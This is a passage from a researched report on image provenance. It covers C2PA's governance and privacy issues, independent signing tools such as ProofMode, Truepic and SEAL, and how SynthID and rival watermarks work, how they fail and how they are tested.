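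C2PA's patent terms count against the charge. In the earlier agreement, C2PA chose the patent policy of the World Wide Web Consortium (W3C), which sets standards for the web. Companies in a working group must license the patents that the specification needs, royalty-free, to members and non-members. A company can exclude a patent by giving notice in time. Under the 2025 terms, it cannot do this for technology it proposed itself unless it withdraws the proposal within 30 days, and C2PA must publish the exclusions with the final text. The earlier agreement also put the specification under a licence that lets anyone copy and adapt it with credit, and source code under a similarly permissive licence. A rival could therefore publish its own version of Content Credentials with its own trust list, but the difficulty would be persuading Google, Adobe and others to build that list into their checkers.

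Checking is less tightly controlled than signing. Anyone may write a checker, and developers outside the programme can use whatever list they like. Conforming checkers must consult C2PA's list, as the Content Authenticity Initiative's *Trust lists* explains. The news industry has its own list, IPTC's *Origin Verified News Publishers List*, which includes Agence France-Presse, France Télévisions and the Irish broadcaster RTÉ. Checkers can use it to recognise a publisher by name, which they can't do with C2PA's list of certificate issuers.

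The loose rules for checkers could be a form of capture, but they are poor evidence that the committee wrote them for itself, because they help ProofMode and other independent builders as much as committee members. C2PA also says the leniency protects the privacy of people who check pictures. Adobe and Google, which make checkers and sit on the committee, do avoid work when the specification leaves revocation checks optional, and readers may see a forged picture reported as valid.

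The signing rules are the strongest evidence for the charge of capture. Some control is necessary, since the Nikon Z6 III showed how one faulty product can put a genuine signature on a fake. The Content Authenticity Initiative's *Raising the bar for trust* defends the programme by comparing it with Wi-Fi and Bluetooth certification, which verify that devices from different makers work together. That defence is weakened because C2PA does not test the products. It relies on documents and legal agreements, which favour companies with compliance staff, whatever the quality of their software, and protect the public less than an inspection would. The rules come close to capture as defined here, because the burden falls hardest on outsiders and some of it does little for security.

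It is less clear that the committee's incumbents profit from this arrangement. The companies that benefit most directly are those that sell certificates and help with applications, among them DigiCert, SSL and TrustAsia, which are general members without a seat on the committee. Truepic, the one committee member known to have sold certificates as a business, is an independent builder. The independent audits that Golaszewski and colleagues recommend would make the programme safer, but if each applicant had to pay for its own, small developers would find it harder to enter. C2PA could avoid this by spending its own income on audits of small and open-source products, whose published code would be cheaper to examine.

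### Identity and privacy

For some people, a signed history is a greater risk than being left out of the system. A press photographer may want her name on her pictures, but someone who films soldiers at a checkpoint may be in danger if anyone can trace the video. The World Privacy Forum, a US non-profit research group, examined this conflict in *Privacy, Identity and Trust in C2PA*, a technical review it finished in mid-2025.

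Early versions of the C2PA specification allowed statements about "identified humans", but version 2.0 removed them in January 2024. A signature now identifies the product that made the record, and the core specification has no place for the user's name. According to C2PA's FAQs, this keeps the core specification as private as possible, and particular groups of users are writing extensions for cases where people understand the risks of being named.

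The most important extension comes from the Creator Assertions Working Group (CAWG), which formed a month after the removal. Under its rules, a company called an identity claims aggregator collects evidence of who someone is, such as a social media account or a government identity document, verifies it, and adds the result to a particular file's manifest. SSL points out that a certificate for signing identities works only together with a C2PA certificate for the surrounding manifest. A newspaper that adds its own name therefore still depends on a product that has passed C2PA's programme.

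The World Privacy Forum accepts that naming is optional under the specification, but worries about what happens when someone other than the creator makes that choice. C2PA's own assessment of possible harms raises the same danger, warning that a government could issue certificates to all its citizens and use them to suppress speech or persecute journalists. This would require tools that demand such certificates. The free, open specification answers the charge of capture, but it also means C2PA cannot stop anyone from building these tools.

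A file can identify someone without naming them. A technical expert who tested C2PA on an election observation mission told the forum's researchers that wider use would increase the threat of persecution, because the metadata can point to a particular phone and its owner. C2PA says creators should choose what to include and can later delete sensitive details, such as location. They cannot delete the record of actions such as crops and colour changes, and the manifest shows that they deleted something and usually what kind of information it was.

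C2PA's guidance on user interfaces requires a product to get the creator's clear consent before it starts collecting such data. However, C2PA's description of the conformance programme lists only the specification, the certificate policy and the security requirements as standards that products must meet, not the interface guidance. C2PA could use its control over trusted signatures to benefit the people most at risk by making consent a condition of certification. That would still not affect the makers of uncertified tools.

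### Pictures without a trusted record

The forum also objects that C2PA's system may cast doubt on people who never use it. Under C2PA's interface guidance, a step signed by someone outside the trust list can appear to viewers as an "untrusted edit" and as invalid. An electoral researcher on the observation mission found that credentials from certificates outside the list produced warnings of "unknown" origin, and thought these would confuse the public and make people distrust genuine footage.

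C2PA's middle grade, "valid", shows that a file is intact even if its signer is not on C2PA's trust list. Few viewers are likely to understand the difference between "valid" and "trusted", and an app that displays only trusted credentials hides it, as one early adopter's did, according to the forum. Free code and a free specification do not solve this problem, because the observers' files were already signed and the problem was who recognised the signatures.

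In July 2025 the forum also found that C2PA had not published its criteria for the trust list or the names of those who applied them. C2PA has since partly addressed this complaint by publishing its certificate policy and the list itself. Applicants can now see the requirements in advance, but C2PA still judges applications to a programme that it designed.

Photographers depend on the camera maker, which applies to C2PA for its cameras. One maker told the forum that it would offer the C2PA function only to selected media organisations, which would have to buy an extra licence. Sony's *Camera Authenticity Solution* now has a version for individual photographers, which covers still pictures but not video. A freelancer whose camera lacks the function cannot apply to C2PA in her own name, because the programme certifies only products.

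## Signing tools from start-ups, non-profits and individuals

A freelance photographer whose camera cannot sign pictures can take them with a phone app that does, register them in a public ledger, or sign the files herself with a key that she publishes through her own web domain. Start-ups, non-profits, a university laboratory and an individual programmer built these tools, and some of the tools are older than C2PA. Most of the builders have since adopted C2PA's format, because a signature is of little use if existing checkers cannot read it.

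### Truepic and controlled capture

Truepic sells software that takes photographs and signs them straight away. For example, an insurer that wants pictures of a damaged roof orders an inspection, and the customer takes them through Truepic's software. This leaves the customer little chance to substitute an old photograph or an AI-generated one.

To reach a wider public and grow, Truepic needed to be built into phones' own camera apps and social platforms, according to Axios' *Truepic acquires rival startup to combat deepfakes* (2018). Its chief executive, Jeff McGregor, thought that would probably take ten years, so Truepic started with industries that would pay immediately. It also bought a rival, Izitru, to handle pictures taken without Truepic's software, and made the image-forensics researcher Hany Farid an adviser. Phones began signing pictures within those ten years, but Google did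 this in the Pixel's own camera app, using the specification that Truepic had helped to start.

Large companies also put money into Truepic. Biometric Update reported that it had raised almost $10 million before 2021. In September 2021 it raised another $26 million in a round led by M12, Microsoft's venture fund, with Adobe, Sony's innovation fund and Hearst Ventures among the other investors (Truepic, 2021). Truepic, Adobe and Microsoft had founded C2PA together seven months earlier. These investments make Truepic a less certain counterweight to Microsoft and Adobe than the BBC is, though they don't show how Truepic votes on the steering committee.

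Truepic also supplied signing certificates to other members. Neal Krawetz, a forensics specialist and longtime critic of C2PA, examined the certificates inside signed pictures for his blog post *C2PA and Untrusted Certificates* (2024). He found that Truepic had issued certificates for the BBC, the AI company Hugging Face, and OpenAI's DALL-E image generator and ChatGPT. At the time, OpenAI relied on Truepic, a much smaller company, to vouch for its signatures.

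Truepic's announcements in 2026 are nearly all about insurance, lending and retail. According to its Newsroom, the insurance data company Verisk added Truepic to its claims software in May and to its claims database in September. Mortgage and construction lenders gained access in June through the property data company Cotality. In January, TechIntelPro's *Truepic Appoints Kerry Whorton Cooper to its Board of Advisors* (2026) described the company as a provider of "visual risk intelligence". These customers avoid the biggest weakness of signed files, which is that social networks can strip the manifest. An insurer, for example, chooses the software, receives the picture directly and reads the result itself.

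### The gap between the lens and the signature

ProofMode works similarly but serves people who may have no institution funding them. Guardian Project, a group that develops privacy software, has built it since 2013 with the human rights organisation WITNESS and the design studio Okthanks. It is mainly meant to help people who film abuses show later that their footage is genuine. *"Proof Mode" for your Smartphone Camera* (Schneier, 2017) describes how the app signed supporting data about each photo or video and stored it with the file. Bruce Schneier, a security expert, called it a good step that did not solve every problem with fake photos.

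A reader named Bogdan Kulynych raised the main objection in a comment under the post. Anyone who controls the phone can sign any set of sensor readings together with any picture, so it is unclear what the signature proves. The objection still applies to apps that use C2PA. *Signing Right Away* (2025) explains that such an app can certify only that it received certain pixels on a certain device and signed them. If an attacker feeds a fake video stream into the phone, the app cannot detect that the images never came through the lens.

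Builders have tried to close this gap by signing closer to the point of capture. Guardian Project's *Proofmode and C2PA* says that ProofMode now offers a service that verifies the device, alongside its camera app, its checker and toolkits for other developers. *Secure Enclave Signing* (2022) describes a prototype that Starling Lab, a research group at Stanford University that develops provenance methods for journalism, history and law, built that year with the phone maker HTC and the start-up Numbers. The phone kept the signing key inside a protected chip, where other software could not reach it.

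The lab then applied the idea to professional cameras. In work that included a project with Canon and Reuters, it tested cameras that sign a C2PA manifest at capture, using a key that nobody can extract or copy from its protected chip (Starling Lab's *Authenticated Camera Capture* gives the details). This stops a thief from using the key on another device to sign as the camera. It doesn't fully answer Kulynych's objection, because the chip will sign whatever pixels the camera's software passes to it.

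*Signing Right Away* proposes encrypting the picture on its way from the sensor to a protected part of the processor, which then signs it. Researchers at ETH Zurich, a Swiss university, go further and sign the picture inside the sensor chip at the moment of capture. This removes the software in between, but the sensor will still sign a photograph of a screen, so PetaPixel's headline, *Researchers Come Up With Foolproof Method to Certify Real Photos* (2026), overstates the result. Camera makers would also have to build the chips, so a small developer could not implement the method alone.

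ProofMode remains a working tool with a checker that C2PA has certified, though it is small compared with the companies on the steering committee. WITNESS is a general member of C2PA and also a critic of it. McCollum cites a 2026 WITNESS paper on the surveillance risk that Content Credentials create. The two roles are compatible because the people ProofMode serves need their footage believed and may also need to stay unidentified.

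Starling Lab has expanded its work from photographs to AI images. Its *Comfy C2PA Signer* is a free add-on for ComfyUI, a program for building AI image workflows. It attaches a Content Credential to each image as it is made. The lab expects newsrooms, archives and courts to benefit. The add-on relies on image makers being honest, since anyone who wants to deceive an editor can leave it out.

### Registries on a blockchain

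A picture that already exists can't be signed at capture, but an archive can record its hash and compare it later. Starling Lab (2024) likens this to the seal on a lorry, which shows that nobody has opened the doors since someone fitted it, but not what happened before. Others still have to trust the archive about when it recorded the hash. A blockchain, a ledger that many computers copy and check, reduces the need for that trust because the archive cannot quietly rewrite an old entry.

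Numbers, the start-up from the HTC project, runs such a ledger under the name Numbers Protocol. A user captures or uploads a picture, the system certifies it and writes an entry, and anyone can check the entry afterwards. The picture's description follows the C2PA format, and the blockchain serves as storage. *Securing the Visual Record* (Melcher, 2026) reports more than 67 million registered assets, of which 150,000, or about one in 450, were "fully verified". The larger number measures how much people have submitted, not how often readers have looked anything up.

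The ledger also cannot prove who took a picture, because someone who copies the freelancer's photograph and registers it before she does will have the earlier entry. A reader who has only a cropped screenshot needs a watermark or a soft hash to find the entry, as with C2PA's online repositories.

Numbers has stayed independent while forming ties with larger organisations. It joined C2PA, helped write a standard for indexing media on the Ethereum blockchain, and won a grant from the Google News Initiative in October 2025, according to Melcher, a consultant and C2PA member.

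OpenOrigins, a British competitor, has found another way to earn money from a registry. Fortune (2024) reported that it was launching a marketplace where newsrooms could license their verified footage for AI training. That gives a newsroom a reason to register its archive even if no viewer checks a clip. Fortune also reported that OpenOrigins had raised $4.5 million from the cryptocurrency investor Galaxy and worked with the UK news producer ITN. The company's method for showing which regions of a picture have changed since registration is now an open-source project under the Linux Foundation, which also manages C2PA's money.

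### SEAL and keys published through a domain name

Unlike the other builders in this section, Krawetz rejected C2PA's design outright. His format, the Secure Evidence Attribution Label (SEAL), relies on the Domain Name System (DNS), the public directory that computers use to find the server behind a web address, and has no certificates, issuers or trust list. Domain owners can add short text records to the directory, and email services already publish keys there so that others can check where a message came from.

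Suppose the newspaper wants to sign its flood picture this way. The instructions for Krawetz's free program, *SEAL C*, set out the process:

1. The newspaper's technician generates two matching keys and keeps the private one secret.
2. She places the public key in a text record for the newspaper's domain.
3. The program signs each picture with the private key. The file then carries the signature and the name of the domain.
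4. A reader's checker finds the domain name in the file, fetches the public key from the directory and tests the signature.

If the test succeeds, the reader knows that someone with the newspaper's private key signed the file and that the signed data has not changed. The program handles most common image, audio and video formats, including many camera raw files. It can also embed signatures in PDFs, web pages and plain text, but it does not yet sign live streams.

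Under this arrangement, the newspaper does not have to apply to a conformance programme, prove its business registration or buy a certificate, as it would with C2PA. A volunteer who already owns a domain can set this up in an afternoon. SEAL saves less money now that SSL gives away certificates, as Grove announced, but those are only for products that C2PA has approved, so a volunteer with no registered business still gains a lot from SEAL.

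SEAL also avoids the failure that followed the Nikon Z6 III fault, when checkers missed a revoked certificate. A SEAL checker must fetch the public key to complete a check. If a thief steals a newspaper's private key, the newspaper can remove the public key from the directory so that later checks fail, but every genuine picture signed with that key will fail too.

SEAL does not vet signers. A forger can register a domain that differs from a newspaper's by one letter, publish a key there and sign an AI-generated picture of a flood. The checker will correctly report that the signature matches that domain, and the reader has to notice the spelling. SEAL also lacks the information in C2PA's certificates about which product made the record and how well that product's keys are protected. It is therefore most useful to readers who already know and trust a domain, and of little use when the picture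 comes from a stranger.

Domains can also change owners, which Paquin, a cryptographer who has drafted a way to use web domains as a source of trust inside C2PA, lists among the risks. If the newspaper closes and lets its domain lapse, a buyer can publish new keys and sign in its name. An attacker who can falsify the directory's answers can also supply the wrong key. An add-on called DNSSEC signs the answers, and *Combating the Effects of Cyber-Psychosis* (2025) argues that it offers a secure way to learn a signer's key. SEAL has no central authority of its own, but a registrar can still suspend a domain, and Melcher counts registrars among the authorities on which these systems depend.

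Krawetz has an interest in the comparison because he is a critic of C2PA and the creator of SEAL, a rival to it. In 2024 he complained that C2PA's certificates did not lead back to the issuers that web browsers trust. He found no exceptions among the more than 2,500 pictures with C2PA signatures that FotoForensics, his picture-analysis site, had received. To demonstrate the problem, he created his own root certificate and used it to sign pictures in other companies' names. C2PA has since published rules for joining its trust list, which partly answers the complaint. Krawetz praised the browsers' list for its strict vetting and auditing, but SEAL does not vet signers at all.

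SEAL has also had much less outside scrutiny than C2PA. Melcher says a working group at UMBC is evaluating both formats, but the group's own page, *Provenance and Authenticity Standards Assessment Working Group*, mentions only C2PA. Krawetz wrote the C2PA study with researchers from the same university, so a favourable verdict from UMBC would carry less weight than one from elsewhere. Melcher also reports SEAL's promise of "tamper-proof" files, which is an overstatement. Anyone can alter a SEAL file or delete its signature, and a checker can at most detect the change.

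By early 2026 SEAL was complete and working, but no major platform had adopted it. Two other proposals share its core idea but not its format. *C2PA For Social Media* (2025), a blog post, argues that a list of approved news publishers cannot work for decentralised social networks, whose tens of thousands of servers belong to co-operatives, university departments or groups of friends. It proposes that each server sign pictures with the key it already uses to secure its web connections. In Paquin's draft, the signer publishes certificates at a fixed address on its own website, where a checker can compare them with the one in the manifest. Both proposals keep C2PA's manifest and change only who vouches for the signer, which large companies may find easier to accept than a new format.

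### Companies that sell services around C2PA

Other firms accept C2PA as it stands and sell what it leaves out. Digimarc, an established watermarking company, held a webinar with the certificate seller SSL on making Content Credentials more trustworthy and durable. Together they address unrecognised signers and stripped manifests, two ways a credential can fail. Imatag also sells a watermark for recovering stripped manifests and works with the news agency Agence France-Presse.

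Camera Bits, a small software company, makes Photo Mechanic, a program press photographers have used for decades. If a photographer's software saves a new version of a signed picture without extending the provenance record, the link to the camera breaks before an editor sees the picture. In February 2026 the company said it planned to support C2PA, after the photographer Nick Didlick wrote that it was developing a tool to keep the record valid from capture to output (PetaPixel's *Photo Mechanic to Support C2PA, Giving Photographers Proof of Authorship* (2026)).

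All these businesses depend on decisions that others make. C2PA keeps the list of certificate issuers and another list of watermarks that can point to a stored manifest. The makers of checking tools decide whether to look for a given watermark. Camera Bits needs C2PA to certify its program before checking tools will treat its signatures as trusted, and it needs Canon, Nikon and Sony to keep signing photos in their cameras. None of these companies has a seat on C2PA's steering committee. Their position is comfortable as long as the large members don't offer the same services. Adobe already gives away the code for writing and reading credentials, so a service that does little more than that could easily lose its customers.

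### Ideas that the large companies took up

The clearest case of independent builders coming first is signing a picture as the camera takes it. ProofMode was doing this by 2017 and Truepic was selling it by 2018, both before Adobe announced its Content Authenticity Initiative. Truepic also has documented ties to the large companies' work. It co-founded C2PA, received money from Microsoft's fund and Adobe, and its certificates appear in OpenAI's images. ProofMode's early date shows only that it came first. WITNESS could have brought lessons from ProofMode to C2PA's working groups, but no published source so far traces a particular rule back to the app.

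Imatag's influence is easier to document. In 2018 it examined 50,000 images on 750 websites and found that 80% had lost their metadata, which helped show why signed metadata needed a backup such as a watermark. According to Melcher, C2PA's guidance for developers cites that result, and C2PA's list of approved watermarks includes Imatag's.

Starling Lab's camera work is harder to credit to either large companies or independent builders alone. Canon was a partner, phone makers had already built the protected chips, and the format came from C2PA. The lab's contribution was testing these together with a news agency under working conditions.

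Outsiders have also changed C2PA by finding faults in it. The Pixel 10 Pro and version 2.3 of the specification incorporate suggestions from Golaszewski and colleagues, one of whom is Krawetz. This suggests that his criticism has affected far more signed pictures than SEAL has.

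## SynthID and rival watermarks for images, audio and video

A watermark can remain in a file after the signed record attached to it is lost, and Google now relies more on this. Since August 2026, users have been able to remove Google's visible mark from AI content, but the invisible SynthID mark stays (Bonk, *Google will now allow users to remove visible watermarks from AI content*, 2026). Meta, Adobe and Microsoft have built rival watermarking tools that anyone can download, and specialist firms such as Imatag, Digimarc and Steg.AI sell their own.

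### One network hides the signal, another reads it

SynthID and most of its rivals use two neural networks, an encoder and a decoder. The encoder takes a finished picture and a string of bits called the payload, and returns a picture that looks the same but has slightly different pixels. The decoder takes any picture and estimates whether it has a watermark and what each bit of the payload is.

Developers train the two networks together. In each round the encoder marks a picture, software crops, compresses or adds noise to it, and the decoder has to find the mark anyway. The decoder also sees unmarked pictures with the same damage, so that it learns not to raise false alarms. Gowal, Bunel and colleagues (2025), in *SynthID-Image*, write Google's version of this goal as follows:

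minimise the average of ℓ(g(τ(f(x))), +1) + ℓ(g(τ(x)), −1), while keeping d(x, f(x)) ≤ ε

Here x is a picture, f the encoder, τ a random edit and g the decoder, which should output +1 for a marked picture and −1 for an unmarked one. The penalty ℓ grows when the output is wrong. The last part limits d, the visible difference between the marked picture and the original, to ε, the most that Google will accept.

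That limit forces a compromise. A stronger mark survives more damage but is easier to see, and a longer payload must fit within the same small amount of change to the image. Google prioritizes appearance because its product teams compete on image quality. During development, staff compare the original and marked versions side by side and try to pick out the marked one. The team wants them to succeed only about half the time, as they would by guessing. Some images, such as logos in flat colours, have almost nowhere to hide a signal, and Google can choose not to mark nearly uniform images.

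SynthID adds its watermark after a model has generated the image. Other methods build the mark into the generation process, which can avoid any loss of quality but ties the mark to one type of model. Google chose to add the mark afterwards because it wanted one encoder for all its current and future models. This also lets other companies, such as OpenAI, use SynthID without changing their generators.

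An encoder is hard to replace once it is in use. Google can update the decoder whenever it learns of a new attack, but pictures already in circulation keep the mark they received, so later decoders must still recognise old marks, even if those marks have weaknesses.

According to Rijo's *Explaining SynthID* (2026), SynthID puts its audio watermark in the waveform itself. It marks every frame of a video (Google DeepMind, 2024) and treats the soundtrack separately. Google's Gemini chatbot can therefore report a mark in the sound between the tenth and twentieth seconds of a clip and none in the pictures, which is useful when someone has put a synthetic voice over real footage. Gowal and colleagues tested only still images, but they expect their lessons about deployment and attacks to apply to audio too.

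### Choosing how much evidence counts as a match

The decoder produces a score, and the operator decides how high it must be to count as a detection. For example, Stable Signature, an open scheme from Meta's researchers, has a 48-bit payload. Suppose the maker embeds the same 48 bits in all its pictures, and the checker counts how many it reads correctly. A freshly marked picture should match on nearly all of them. An unmarked picture contains no message, so the decoder's output is close to random and about 24 bits will match by chance.

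If the operator requires at least 41 of the 48 bits to match, an unmarked image raises a false alarm only when seven or fewer bits differ by chance. This happens in 87,825,941 of the 2⁴⁸ (about 281 trillion) possible readings, so the chance is about 3 in 10 million, or roughly 310 false alarms per billion unmarked images checked.

A stricter threshold causes fewer false alarms but more missed watermarks. The last column below assumes that the decoder has a 90% chance of reading each bit correctly after cropping and compression.

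| Matches required (of 48) | False alarms per billion unmarked images | Marked images still detected |
|---|---|---|
| 41 | about 310 | 90% |
| 42 | about 50 | 80% |
| 44 | fewer than 1 | 47% |

Longer payloads ease this conflict. With 256 bits, an unmarked picture would match at least three quarters of them less than once in a quadrillion tries, again assuming each bit is a fair coin flip.

That assumption is the weak point. Gowal and colleagues point to earlier work showing that a decoder's guesses on unmarked pictures usually don't behave like fair coins. Some bits lean one way, so the true error rate can differ from the calculated one. Google instead runs the decoder on a large set of pictures that it knows to be unmarked. When a new picture arrives, the system computes

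p = (1 + the number of unmarked pictures that scored at least as high) / (n + 1)

where n is the size of the set. If the operator reports a mark only when p is 0.001 or less, the false-positive rate is at most 0.1%, provided the set resembles what people upload. The smallest value p can take is 1/(n + 1), so reaching 3 in 10 million this way would take more than three million pictures. Google can run the same calculation on marked pictures and have the checker give no verdict when the evidence is unclear.

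Even a low false-alarm rate matters when a tool is used at this scale. A rate of 0.1%, which Google used in its published tests, would produce a million false alarms per billion unmarked pictures. Gowal and colleagues are interested in "very low" rates, far below 1%, but they don't give the rate that Google's public checker uses.

Detection mistakes reach the public. In October, the British fact-checking charity Full Fact (2026) reported that Google's detector had described five images shared by politicians as "made or edited" with AI, although the people who posted them denied it. Google then updated the tool. Five disputed images are too few to estimate an error rate.

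### Who may embed, detect and test

Gowal and colleagues write that a company can deploy a watermark by keeping it in-house, offering it to other companies as a service, or publishing the networks. Google now does the first two with SynthID.

| Watermark | Who may embed it | Who may detect it | Who may test it |
|---|---|---|---|
| SynthID (Google) | Google and partners, including OpenAI, ElevenLabs, Kakao and NVIDIA | Anyone, through checkers that Google and its partners run | Outsiders, but only through those checkers |
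| Pixel Seal, Video Seal, AudioSeal (Meta), TrustMark (Adobe), InvisMark (Microsoft) | Anyone | Anyone | Anyone, on their own computer |
| Commercial marks from Imatag, Digimarc and Steg.AI | Customers | Customers, and others the vendor admits | Whoever the vendor admits |

Google opened its image and video detector worldwide on 7 October 2026 and said the detector would soon work on output from Apple's models (Romero, *Google's SynthID AI content detector expands globally*, 2026). Sharing the encoder is riskier than sharing the detector, because a partner with the encoder has the same picture with and without the watermark, and such pairs make the watermark much easier to study and attack. Payloads must also differ between partners so that the decoder can tell OpenAI's pictures from Google's.

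Open code gives outsiders much more to test, but it doesn't always let them check a particular picture. Meta puts invisible marks on images from its own AI tools and publishes several watermarking models. Gowal and colleagues noted in October 2025 that Meta had no public service for checking its marks. Readers can test Meta's code thoroughly and still not know whether a suspicious picture came from Meta's products.

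Open encoders also make forgery easier. Anyone can use Pixel Seal to mark a genuine photograph, and a checker that tested only whether that mark was present would treat the photograph as AI-made. Gowal and colleagues therefore think open systems need payloads derived from a private key, which a forger couldn't produce.

Imatag, a small vendor, has published several watermarking models, including one based on Stable Signature, while its paid service appears to concentrate on tracking content and finding the source of leaks. A company might give each recipient of a confidential picture a differently marked copy, then read the mark if one appears online. A secret detector suits this work because only the company needs to run it, and the leaker can't use it to test edits. A label meant for the public needs a detector that anyone can use, so attackers can test their edits against it.

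### Google's results on ordinary handling

Gowal and colleagues tested SynthID-O, the version Google offers to partners, against seven models from five other watermarking projects. They used 10,000 photographs and 30 kinds of edit, including crops, rotations, colour filters, compression, noise and text overlays. They tried each edit at random strengths and at its most severe, and set each detector so that its false-positive rate averaged 0.1% across the severe edits. The table gives the share of watermarked photographs each detector found in the severe tests.

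| Watermark | Payload | All 30 edits | Crops, rotations and similar | Several edits combined |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SynthID-O (Google) | 136 bits | 99.7% | 100.0% | 98.1% |
| Watermark Anything (Meta) | 32 bits | 83.4% | 76.0% | 56.0% |
| Video Seal 1.0 (Meta) | 256 bits | 77% | 52% | 31% |
| TrustMark, better version (Adobe) | 100 bits | 69% | 26% | 21% |
| InvisMark (Microsoft) | 100 bits | 60% | 50% | 7% |

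SynthID-O also did best on appearance. Human raters looked for flaws in 1,000 images, with and without each mark, and gave 10,000 ratings per watermark. StegaStamp, an academic scheme that survived many single edits perfectly, produced the most visible flaws.

Google chose the edits used in the comparison, and it develops SynthID to withstand a range of edits that it selected by hand. Its rivals trained their models on other lists of edits, some without rotations or flips, so SynthID-O's lead may partly reflect better preparation for the edits tested. SynthID-O also has a separate output for detection, whereas most rivals were scored by counting correct bits. That advantage is small, because SynthID-O still detected about 98.9% of marked pictures when Google scored it by its bits. Outsiders can repeat the tests of the rivals, whose code is public, but not those of SynthID-O. The results also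 don't cover the version of SynthID that marks Google's own images.

Detecting a mark is easier than reading its payload. After the severe combined edits, SynthID-O recovered 89.5% of its bits, so on average about 14 of the 136 were wrong. Unless the payload has enough redundancy to correct such errors, a checker might detect a SynthID mark without learning whose model made the picture.

SynthID has survived wide sharing at least once. In July 2026 an AI-generated picture falsely showed the US senator Mitch McConnell in a hospital bed, and the fact-checking site Snopes found SynthID in it after people had shared it widely, according to eWeek's *Google SynthID Helped Expose a Viral McConnell Deepfake* (2026). We can learn little from such cases about how often the mark survives, because successes get reported but nobody notices a fake that has lost its mark.

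Independent researchers have found that no single mark suits every purpose. In *Made to Measure* (2026), each deployment is a request with its own requirements, to be met by one mark or a combination. The best single watermark satisfied 73% of requests, a combination chosen for each request satisfied 96%, and applying all three available marks satisfied 94%. Most of the gain therefore came from using several marks, and choosing among them for each request added less than two percentage points. According to the same paper, laboratory measurements may not hold for a user's own pictures, so Google's figures also call for caution.

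### Tests of deliberate removal

A watermark that survives cropping may still fail against someone deliberately trying to remove it. The best-known contest to test this, "Erasing the Invisible", took place at the 2024 meeting of NeurIPS, a leading machine-learning conference. Entrants received varying amounts of information about the invisible watermarks and tried to remove them without spoiling the images. According to Nemecek and colleagues, the winning system could remove a variety of watermarks while keeping visual quality high. Both watermarks and attacks have changed in the two years since.

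In July 2025, the University of Waterloo's *Watermarks cannot defend against deepfakes* announced an attack that its researchers say can remove any AI image watermark. The attacker doesn't need to know how the watermark works, or even whether the image has one.

*MarkNull* (August 2026) reports an independent test of SynthID itself, with attacks on 20 pictures from Google's image generator Imagen 3. SynthID withstood one of the attacks but failed badly against stronger ones. This fits Google's own account. Gowal and colleagues say that they hardened SynthID against weak off-the-shelf tools that rebuild a picture with AI, that perfect security is impossible, and that they aim to make attacks difficult and expensive. *MarkNull* attributes the failure to Google adding the mark after generation, but a test of 20 pictures cannot separate that cause from others.

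The sample is also too small to show how reliably SynthID withstands the weaker attack. Even if all 20 marks had survived it, the true survival rate could have been as low as 86%, at 95% confidence.

MarkNull's measurements are also doubtful, because Google hasn't released its detection code and the researchers had to ask the Gemini chatbot whether each picture still had a mark. Journalists have found Gemini's answers inconsistent. In January, The Intercept (2026) asked Gemini several times about one image that the White House had posted on X, and the third result contradicted the first. In July, *Warning* (Schenk, 2026), written for the fact-checking site Lead Stories, described how Gemini appeared to confuse results within a single chat, giving both false positives and false negatives. The detector may have worked correctly while the chatbot misreported its results, since the errors in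 Schenk's tests depended on what else was in the conversation. Outsiders who can reach the detector only through the chatbot can't tell which of the two caused an error.

OpenAI has used Google's SynthID in its images since May 2026, so a difference in how well the two companies' marks survive would not show that one had better technology. The difference could come from different versions or settings, or from the kinds of picture each generator produces. A test that mixed OpenAI images from before and after May 2026 would include some without a SynthID mark.

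### Secrecy and public scrutiny

Google's best argument for secrecy is that attackers do worse when they know less. *Watermarks Attack Watermarks* (2026) reports that in the NeurIPS contest, entrants who knew which method had produced a mark removed more marks than those who didn't. Gowal and colleagues say removal becomes particularly easy once the networks are public, because attackers can test unlimited changes on their own computers. If Google published one version of SynthID, attackers could also practice on it to attack related versions that remain private. A leak would do lasting damage because Google cannot change the marks in pictures already online.

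Cryptographers usually assume that an opponent knows everything about a system except its key, and C2PA's signatures meet that standard. Learned watermarks generally don't, because much of their security depends on keeping their networks secret. The Waterloo result suggests that this secrecy protects watermarks less than it seems to, at least against a capable attacker.

Secrecy also prevents outsiders from measuring SynthID's errors. Anyone can run TrustMark on a million ordinary photographs and count the false alarms. For SynthID, Full Fact had to find individual pictures whose owners disputed the result, and MarkNull's researchers had to work through a chatbot. People whose genuine pictures the detector flags have the most reason to want to know its false-positive rate.

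*Provably Secure Diffusion Watermarking Against Removal Adversaries with Batched Detector Access* (2026) publishes its watermark design and offers a mathematical proof of security against attackers who can submit batches of images to the detector, as a public checker would let them do. The method applies to diffusion models, a common type of image generator, so it couldn't replace a mark that has to work on any model's output. The proof covers only attacks that fit its assumptions.

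Gowal and colleagues mention that a future watermark could carry a payload long enough to hold a cryptographic signature. Anyone could then check the mark with a public key, but only the holder of the private key could make one. This would deal with forgery, though an attacker could still damage the signal until nobody can read it.

Google could answer much of the criticism without publishing the networks. An independent laboratory, working under contract, could run the real detector on millions of unmarked pictures and on marked ones after attacks of increasing strength. It could then publish the error and survival rates. Attackers would learn little from these figures, so secrecy is no reason to withhold them.

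### When the credential and the watermark disagree

Nemecek and colleagues made files whose credential and watermark contradict each other. They started with 500 images generated by Stable Diffusion XL and added Meta's Pixel Seal watermark, which hides 256 bits. They counted the watermark as present if the decoder read at least 75% of the bits correctly. They then signed the images with a manifest that described an edit by a person and left out the field stating that an image is AI-generated. C2PA's specification doesn't require that field, so the manifest complied with it.

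The contradiction remained when the researchers repeated the test after compressing the pictures, cropping them by 10%, and imitating the quality loss of a screenshot shared on social media.

They used their own certificate, so a C2PA checker would mark these manifests as valid but not trusted, and an app that displays only trusted credentials would not show them. This reduces the immediate danger, but the underlying problem remains because a trusted certificate identifies the signing product, whose record may still leave out the AI step.

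As a remedy, they built a checker that reads both signals and compares them. It sorted all 3,500 test images correctly, including 1,500 that had gone through ordinary edits. The perfect score comes from favourable conditions, since the checker knew which watermark and payload to look for and nobody tried to remove or forge the marks. Every test image also came from an AI generator, so the study doesn't show how often the checker would raise a false conflict on real photographs.

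A conflict also doesn't show which signal is wrong. The person who signed the file may have hidden its origin, or someone may have put a forged mark on a genuine photograph. Both signals may be accurate but incomplete, as when a photographer takes a real picture and an AI tool then fills in one corner. A checker should therefore report the disagreement and show both records, without declaring the picture fake.

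Such a check also needs access to both signals. An independent developer can combine the open C2PA code with TrustMark or Pixel Seal, as Nemecek and colleagues did with Pixel Seal. Checking for SynthID requires Google's detector, so only Google and its partners could run this check on the pictures they mark.

### Which combinations Microsoft considers reliable

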